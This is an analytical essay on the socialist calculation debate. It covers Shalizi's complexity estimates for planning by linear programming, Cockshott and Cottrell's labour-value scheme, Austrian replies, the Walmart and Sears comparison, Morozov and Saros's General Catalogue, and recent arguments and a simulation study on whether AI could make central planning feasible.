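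### *Red Plenty* and the thousand-year plan

Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty* (2010) is historical fiction about the Soviet scientists and economists who hoped that mathematics would make the planned economy rich. In an early chapter, Kantorovich thinks of linear programming while scheming to get some shoes. Spufford also portrays the managers who lied to planners and the forces that blocked reform. One passage describes a paper rejecting Glushkov's plan to run the economy by computer, on the estimate that the best machine available would need about a hundred million years.

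The book prompted the American statistician Cosma Shalizi to ask whether modern computers would do any better. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered linear programming for the whole economy. The best guarantee then known for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error the planner will tolerate. If m and n grow together, the steps grow as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

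Commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million variables on a desktop machine in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. He used a figure of about 12 million products for the Soviet economy. But a plan has to treat a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow as different products, or it will leave out transport. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

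Shalizi also pointed out that accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the computing time depends on ε only through its logarithm. As far as anyone knew, calculating prices alone, as Kantorovich's followers wanted, was as hard as calculating the whole plan. Trading in pairs, by contrast, can approach a set of equilibrium prices in about n² log(1/ε) steps, a result he took from the economist Robert Axtell. Trading is faster partly because the outcome is allowed to depend on who happens to trade with whom.

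Inputs that don't vary with output create a different difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few people are on it. Suppose a plant takes 100 hours of labour to open and 1 hour per tonne to run, and a town needs 10 tonnes. Using one plant takes 110 hours, and splitting the work between two takes 210. Linear programming assumes that a mixture of two good plans is about as good as either, which is false here. The planner has to decide whether to open each plant, and forty such decisions allow about a trillion combinations. Software often finds good answers to such problems, but nobody has a general method that is sure to find the best one in reasonable time.

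### Adding up a plan and choosing one

Readers replied that Cockshott had already shown central planning to be tractable. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) looked at Cockshott's 1990 paper, though not the book, and was unimpressed. As he read it, the algorithm starts with a finished list of outputs and a single recipe for each, then adds up the resources they require. He argued that choosing the outputs and recipes is the harder problem, and that adding up the resources is at best one step planners would repeat many times while solving it. He called it "preposterously optimistic" to think otherwise.

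The distinction is correct, and it explains why the two sides' estimates differ so much. The time needed to add up labour grows in proportion to the number of products, so counting each product separately in a thousand places would raise it from 17 minutes to about twelve days on the old supercomputer. Doing so would multiply the time for Shalizi's problem by 30 billion.

But his description of Cockshott's algorithm does not match the one in the book, where the program starts with targets for consumer goods and existing stocks of machines and materials, then moves the targets up or down until they fit those stocks. If sheep are scarce and chemical plants have spare capacity, it can cut the target for wool jumpers and raise the one for acrylic. A "harmony" score, borrowed from research on neural networks, falls steeply when output is below target and rises only gently above it. This keeps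 the program from using every spare knitting machine to make a single product, such as fluorescent jerseys. The planners still supply the targets, but they can base them on what sold in the last period, so they do not have to rank millions of goods against each other from scratch.

Labour values are also more useful for choosing methods than Shalizi allows. Suppose a second way of growing corn takes 6 hours of labour and 0.05 units of steel. If a unit of steel takes 10 hours to make, the second method takes 6.5 hours in total, against 6 for the first, so planners reject it. Samuelson showed in 1951 that the methods that need the least labour stay the same whatever mix of goods consumers want, provided that labour is the only input that nobody produces, inputs rise in proportion to output, and each process has a single product. Planners in such an economy could choose methods by labour value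 and add up the inputs required, without linear programming.

The conditions fail when the steel mills are already at full capacity. An extra unit of steel may then be worth more than 10 hours, and above about 13.3 hours the second way of growing corn is better. Labour values don't reflect this. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that existing stocks matter less the longer the plan runs, since industry can build more mills. That helps with a twenty-year plan, but Shalizi's objection still holds for next year's plan, and for land in any year.

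Shalizi noted that Cockshott had stated the optimisation problem properly in some later papers but had not discussed how much harder it is to solve. In *Von Mises, Kantorovich and in-natura calculation* (2010), Cockshott defended linear programming as a way to compare methods of production in physical units. Linear programming is a better answer to Mises than labour values because it can account for every scarce resource, but it requires the harder calculation.

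### Faster methods and the result of November 2026

Shalizi's thousand-year estimate combines a measured speed on ordinary problems with a worst-case guarantee, and in linear programming actual speed can be far better than the guarantee. The simplex method is still widely used after nearly 80 years, and Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) quotes the mathematician Sophie Huiberts as saying that "nobody's seen it not be fast."

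Newer software for very large problems, such as Google's PDLP and its versions for graphics processors, repeatedly makes small corrections to a trial plan and trial prices. Each round takes little more than two passes through the table of coefficients, so the work grows in proportion to the number of entries that are not blank. Suppose each of Shalizi's 12 billion variables appears in ten constraints. A round then takes about half a trillion operations, and 100,000 rounds take 5 × 10¹⁶. A large supercomputer that managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would finish in under a minute, or perhaps in hours if we include delays in passing results between processors. The number of rounds is the least certain part of this estimate, because it varies greatly from problem to problem and nobody can know it for an economy without trying. Still, a thousand years is no longer a safe estimate, even for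 a plan of this size.

In November 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to the two main open problems in the theory (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, dates the release to 24 November. One solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Earlier methods had a guaranteed maximum number of steps that grew with the number of variables, constraints and digits in the data. The new algorithm's maximum depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

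This is a major result in the theory of computation, but it helps planners little. An algorithm that took n⁶ steps would count as strongly polynomial, yet with 12 billion variables it would need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The length of the numbers was never the main obstacle either, because few economic data are reliable beyond three or four digits, and in Shalizi's formula, going from three correct digits to six only doubles the time.

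OpenAI's other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so a simplex method that moves strictly from corner to corner cannot be efficient on every problem. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real software does not work that way and the smallest example in the proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Neither result makes problems with fixed costs easier to solve.

### The Austrian replies

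Austrian economists treated the proposal with some respect. Brewster (2004), in *Review of Towards a New Socialism?*, thought that Cockshott and Cottrell had come about as close to a serious modern Marxist economics as anyone was likely to. He granted that they had answered one version of the calculation argument, but thought their answer only strengthened the case that socialist calculation is impossible and that valuing goods in labour is an illusion. Horwitz (1996), in *Money, money prices, and the socialist calculation debate*, had earlier discussed money prices, which the scheme abolishes for everything enterprises use.

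The disagreement is about what a price for steel has to reflect. In a market, people who want the steel for different purposes bid against each other, and each gives up something to get it. A labour value depends only on the production methods in use. If engineers found a use that made steel twice as valuable, its labour value would stay at 10 hours. Cockshott and Cottrell can answer that the new use would lead to consumer goods that sell above their labour value, and planners would then expand production of those goods. This seems right for goods already in the shops, though the adjustment would take at least one planning period.

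It works less well for new goods, especially those with fixed costs. Suppose a new product takes 100 hours to set up in each period and 1 hour per unit to make, and that a batch of q units sells out at 26 − q tokens each. A trial batch of 4 sells at 22 tokens but has a labour value of 26 hours a unit, so the authority cuts its orders until the product disappears. A batch of 10 sells at 16 against a labour value of 11, so the authority orders more, up to 20 units, where price and labour value are both 6. The product survives only if the first batch is larger than 5.

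Cottrell and Cockshott's own definition would save it, because they call a process uneconomic only if there is no scale at which buyers would pay its labour value. But to apply the definition, planners would have to know what buyers would pay for 20 units before anyone had made 20, and Cottrell and Cockshott had agreed with Mises that planners lack this kind of knowledge. Private investors lack it too, and many lose money on products nobody wants, but they can back different guesses without first persuading a single office. A planning agency could also set hours aside for experiments, but it would need something other than the ratio of price to labour value to choose among them.

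## From Walmart to AI: the argument since 2019

Cockshott and Cottrell's plan existed only on paper. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski looked for large-scale planning that already worked, and found it inside big companies. In *Yes, a Planned Economy Can Actually Work* (2019), an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, they wrote that if Walmart were a country, its economy would be about the size of Switzerland's. Yet managers decide what goes where within the company, and its stores, warehouses and trucks do not trade with one another.

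The comparison with Switzerland overstates Walmart's size, because it appears to set a company's sales against a country's output. Roughly three-quarters of Walmart's revenue pays for goods that other firms made. Still, the company coordinates a great deal without internal prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its Retail Link system was writing restocking orders for each store and showing suppliers live sales figures. This is a good answer to the data objection for packaged goods on shelves.

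### Walmart, Sears and outside prices

Phillips and Rozworski contrast Walmart with Sears, an older American retailer. Edward Lampert, a hedge-fund manager who bought Sears in 2004, split it into thirty and later forty units, each with its own president, board and profit figures. Rozworski and Phillips (2019) recount in *Failing to Plan*, an excerpt from the book, that the appliance unit had to pay the branding unit to use Kenmore, Sears's own appliance brand, and began giving rival brands better places in the shops.

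Suppose, for example, that Sears as a whole earned $90 on a Kenmore washing machine and $70 on a rival's. If the appliance unit had to pay $30 for the Kenmore name, it would keep only $60 and do better by selling the rival's machine, even though each such sale would cost the company $20.

Sears lost about $10.4 billion between 2011 and 2016. Phillips and Rozworski mostly blame the internal market, though they acknowledge that Walmart and Amazon also took customers. The units neglected the stores, and capital spending fell below 1% of revenue. Kmart had gone bankrupt without an internal market before Lampert merged it with Sears. Sears is good evidence that an internal market can do harm, but we can't tell from one company how much of the decline the market caused.

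The main Austrian reply is that Walmart plans using prices set in markets outside the company. Kónya (2020), in *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, argues that Walmart knows what trucking costs only because others also buy and hire trucks. If it owned every truck in the world, it would have to guess. He describes Walmart as "huge scale, little depth" because it sells many products but mostly performs one step, moving finished goods to buyers. Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the Austrian school, had already argued that this problem limits firms in general. As a firm absorbs the outside markets for things its own units supply to each other, it loses the prices it needs to judge those units.

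Kenmore fits Rothbard's argument quite well. Nobody outside Sears traded the right to use the name, so managers had to invent the fee. Phillips and Rozworski seem right that competition between units hurt the company, and an Austrian also seems right to say that an invented fee is not a market price.

Phillips and Rozworski concede that prices are "still inputs" into corporate planning, but add that firms now also have direct data on what people want. Sam Gindin, another socialist writing in Jacobin, complained in a passage that Econlib quotes that they never explain how to compare the value of different goods. They could borrow Kantorovich's shadow prices, but Walmart does not collect the technical data needed to calculate them, because it can compare suppliers' prices.

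Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, added that losses and bankruptcy eliminate inefficient firms. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and its customers could shop elsewhere. A public agency could also close failing stores, but if it had reorganised every shop in the country the way Lampert reorganised Sears, customers would have had nowhere else to go. The Baffler's sympathetic review admits that rivalry between firms would not arise naturally in a planned economy, and that socialists cannot simply seize Walmart and carry on. Phillips and Rozworski seem to agree, since they called one chapter "Nationalization Is Not Enough".

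### Morozov's wider choice

In "Digital Socialism?", a 2019 essay for the journal *New Left Review*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argued that socialists should stop choosing between the market and a central board.

Morozov started from a book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge, who expected data to displace prices because a price reduces everything a buyer cares about to one number. Passengers on the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, for example, can say how chatty a journey they want. Morozov replied that Hayek never thought prices carried all knowledge. Markets have always had other ways for people to learn about quality and reliability, such as advertising, the press and gossip, and online ratings speed this up. Hayek described competition as largely "competition for reputation or goodwill".

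This is a fair reading of Hayek, but it makes the socialist's task harder. A planner with excellent data on people's opinions would have improved on the gossip but would still have to replace the prices. Morozov also grants the Austrians that a change in price coordinates people only because everyone knows that firms seek profit, so any alternative would have to create its own habits.

Morozov uses the term "feedback infrastructure" for the digital systems that collect and act on data about what people do, want and think. A few technology companies own most of it. Morozov wants to take it away from them and suggests three uses for it.

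He calls one of them "solidarity as a discovery procedure", after Hayek's lecture. People would post problems, or software would detect them, and an algorithm would match each problem with people who had the skills and tools to help. Solutions would go into a common pool without patents. Free software and Wikipedia show that people discover and make useful things without selling them. But copying a program costs almost nothing, so nobody has to go without. A group that designs a better wheelchair needs aluminium that other people also want, and matching the group with wheelchair users does not settle who should get the metal.

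Another use is matching people without prices, as the economist Alvin Roth did for organ donors. Suppose Ana wants to give a kidney to her brother and Ben wants to give one to his wife, but neither kidney is compatible. If Ana's kidney suits Ben's wife and Ben's suits Ana's brother, a computer with the medical data can find the swap. The method works because the list of people is known, their requirements are clear, and nobody has to compare the value of a kidney with that of other goods. Morozov recognizes that most coordination is less clear-cut. For the rest, he turns to Stafford Beer's idea of letting local institutions handle as much complexity as they can, but this leaves open how they would divide scarce materials.

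### Saros's General Catalogue

The remaining use is economic planning without a central board. Morozov takes his model from the American economist Daniel Saros's book *Information Technology and Socialist Construction*. In Morozov's account, it works as follows:

1. Worker councils, which run the workplaces, list their products in an online General Catalogue, a cross between Amazon and Google.
2. At the start of each production cycle, consumers rank the products they want and register how many they will need.
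3. The councils use these registrations and past buying patterns to decide how much to make. They then register their own need for inputs in the catalogue.
4. The councils set prices so as to clear their stock before the next cycle, and may give away goods that hardly anyone wants. Their pay does not depend on sales or profit, although customers' ratings affect their bonuses.
5. Consumers spend a basic income plus bonuses. They may buy things they did not register, but they earn more if their purchases match their forecasts, and more again if they buy fewer items than average.

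If a product runs short, the council can also use the registrations to ration it. Suppose people register 100 bicycles, the council makes 50, and everyone gets half of what they asked for. A household that wants two and expects the shortage should register four. The forecasting bonus might discourage this, since the household would buy fewer than it registered. But an honest household that asked for two and received one would also lose its bonus. The incentive objection therefore applies here too, because the catalogue would need some way to tell the two households apart.

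Saros's catalogue handles discovery better than Cockshott and Cottrell's plan. Their rule could end production of a good product if the first batch was too small. In Saros's system, a council could list the product before making any and see how many people registered for it. Companies already do something similar with advance orders, and Amazon gives discounts to customers who subscribe to regular deliveries.

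However, how much people want depends on the price, which the council sets to clear whatever stock it has. Consumers registering in advance would have to guess that price, and their guesses would affect how much the council produced.

Another problem with the forecasting bonus is that it would make production easier to plan partly by discouraging people from changing their minds. Hayek thought people often find out what they want by seeing what is on offer. Someone who registers for bus travel, then tries a friend's new electric bicycle and buys one, has made a useful discovery but loses part of their bonus for it.

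The catalogue works least well for means of production. If two councils register for the same steel, someone must decide between them, and neither council earns more by using less. Saros concedes that the administrators and scientists who assess scarcity would take on some of the old bureaucrats' role. They would also have to decide whether an untried council deserved a workshop. Morozov hopes that 3D printers and free access to AI will make experiments cheap. They may well do so for bicycle parts, but they won't help much with a steel mill or a drug trial.

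Morozov's best counter-argument is that competition also hides knowledge. Patents restrict the use of discoveries, and energy and drug companies have paid for research that spreads doubt. Markets therefore discover less than Hayek's lecture suggests. Nobody has tried the catalogue, so we don't know how it would compare with markets.

### Sandbu, Pirrong and the electricity grid

AI was a secondary topic in Morozov's essay, but it was the main subject of an August 2026 column by Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator. INDEP, a network of people interested in democratic planning, reprinted the column under the heading *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu opened by writing that if AI fulfils even part of its promise, it could be "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy". He thought AI might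 predict who wants what, and who can make it at what cost, better than prices could ever summarise that information. He pointed to the algorithms that already seem to predict people's tastes.

Craig Pirrong, an American finance professor, replied on his blog in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. Software might predict which car he would buy, he wrote, but not how he values leisure against income, which is private and may change from day to day. Knowledge about production is even harder to collect, because machines break, workers find better ways to use them, and much of what workers learn is never put into words. Companies already struggle to get such information from their own employees, and Pirrong saw no reason to expect an AI to get it easily.

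His most interesting objection is that AI would lose the data Sandbu wanted it to learn from. An AI can study the prices in millions of transactions only while people are making them, and those transactions stop if it takes over the allocation of resources.

This argument is stronger for producer goods such as steel than for consumer goods such as shirts. The proposals by Lange, Cockshott and Cottrell, and Saros all keep shops, so an AI would still have data on what people bought. It would lose the data from trade in machines and materials, where Mises had located the problem. Pirrong also claims that AI is limited to the history in its training data. This is less convincing, because a system can use current orders and sensor readings. It can also prompt a foreman to explain why a machine has stopped, though the foreman may have reasons not to.

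In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Shalizi, who made the thousand-year estimate, and the political scientist Henry Farrell compare language models with markets and bureaucracies as ways of organising relations between people. They note that a model connects its users to the people who wrote the text it learned from. If so, a planning model would also depend on people continuing to write, trade and report.

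Pirrong's example of electricity is more favourable to planning than the title of his post suggests. In much of the United States, a regional operator collects offers from power plants and bids from buyers for each location and hour, sometimes for every five minutes. A computer then selects which plants run. Pirrong compares this to Lange's market socialism. Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts for an hour. One plant offers 70 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour and another offers 80 at $50. The computer takes 70 from the first and 30 from the second. One more megawatt-hour would cost $50, so the price is $50, which is a shadow price in Kantorovich's sense. The software also handles the yes-or-no decision to start a plant, which ordinary linear programming cannot.

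Electricity suits this treatment because a megawatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, and meters can measure it. The operator doesn't have to discover each plant's costs, because the owners submit offers and make or lose money on them. Those offers depend on fuel prices from ordinary markets. Owners still have reasons to misreport their costs. If the city cannot do without the second plant, its owner can ask $500 instead of $50, so operators monitor offers and sometimes cap them.

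### The scholarly argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the more careful case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. In their model, a headquarters and several local managers decide who should own assets such as cafés. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they can use that knowledge even if they fall out with headquarters. If managers cannot pass the knowledge on, local ownership is better, as Hayek would expect. If AI can turn it into data, headquarters can own the cafés, have the knowledge itself, and coordinate them all.

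Let N be the number of cafés and K the number that headquarters has the capacity to process. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the return on effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get alone. With identical managers, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process only five needs λ to be above about 2.5. If AI lets it process all ten, 1.25 is enough.

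Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before modern AI, so it shows what information technology in general may do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions where local decisions may work better, including rare situations with little data, unusual tastes, and periods of innovation.

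Their model predicts bigger companies, not a planned economy. It takes the value of what the cafés produce as given, but a real headquarters learns that value from customers and from prices that other firms help to set. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in a 2023 column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work*, whether markets would still make decentralised use of information when a few giant companies control AI, and Austrians need to answer that question too.

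On the other side, Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that no advance in computing can replace competitive discovery. In a passage reprinted by the P2P Foundation, they say that enthusiasts for AI planning repeat Lange's mistake of treating a knowledge problem as a computational one. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that technical advances do affect whether planning is feasible, and that the debate has already changed because of them.

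Boettke and Candela are right about facts that do not exist until someone tries something. But Hayek's knowledge problem also included knowledge of half-empty ships and idle machines, many of which computers can now track. Dapprich and Greenwood have the stronger argument about these.

### A planner that wins in simulation

In June 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero 2026) reported a computer experiment in which planning seemed to clearly outperform markets. The experiment compared a planner with two market models in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner received consumer demand data with an average error of about 3% and used an input-output table to calculate how much each sector should make. In the market models, 140 firms adjusted output and prices over ten rounds. A scoring program then combined eleven kinds of loss, such as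 unmet demand, inequality and corruption, using many sets of weights.

In the ten main trials, the planner's mean loss was 0.102, compared with 0.268 for the better market model and 0.307 for the other. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, and the better market model left 67%.

Fernández Salguero then explains why we can learn little about real economies from these results. Only the planner used the production table, so the firms never had to buy materials from one another. The program also assigned firms to sectors at random, and with 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors would get none on average. In a representative run, 61 sectors, or 41%, had no firm. No firm could move into them however high the price rose, whereas in a real market a shortage of bread would give someone a reason to open a bakery.

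The scoring also favoured the planner. It fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and it compared total output with what consumers wanted, ignoring the output that industry itself used. In the earlier example of corn and steel, it would count all 100 units of corn as available to consumers, instead of 80.

The most important flaw for Hayek's argument is that the program gave the planner the average of each region's hidden local information. This assumes away much of the data objection. The experiment also did not test discovery, because innovation appeared only as a penalty in the score and nobody invented anything. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version in which both sides face the same technology, see only what they could plausibly know, and can enter new sectors and innovate. That would be a much better test, but the programmer would still have to decide in advance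 which inventions were possible and how much buyers would like them.
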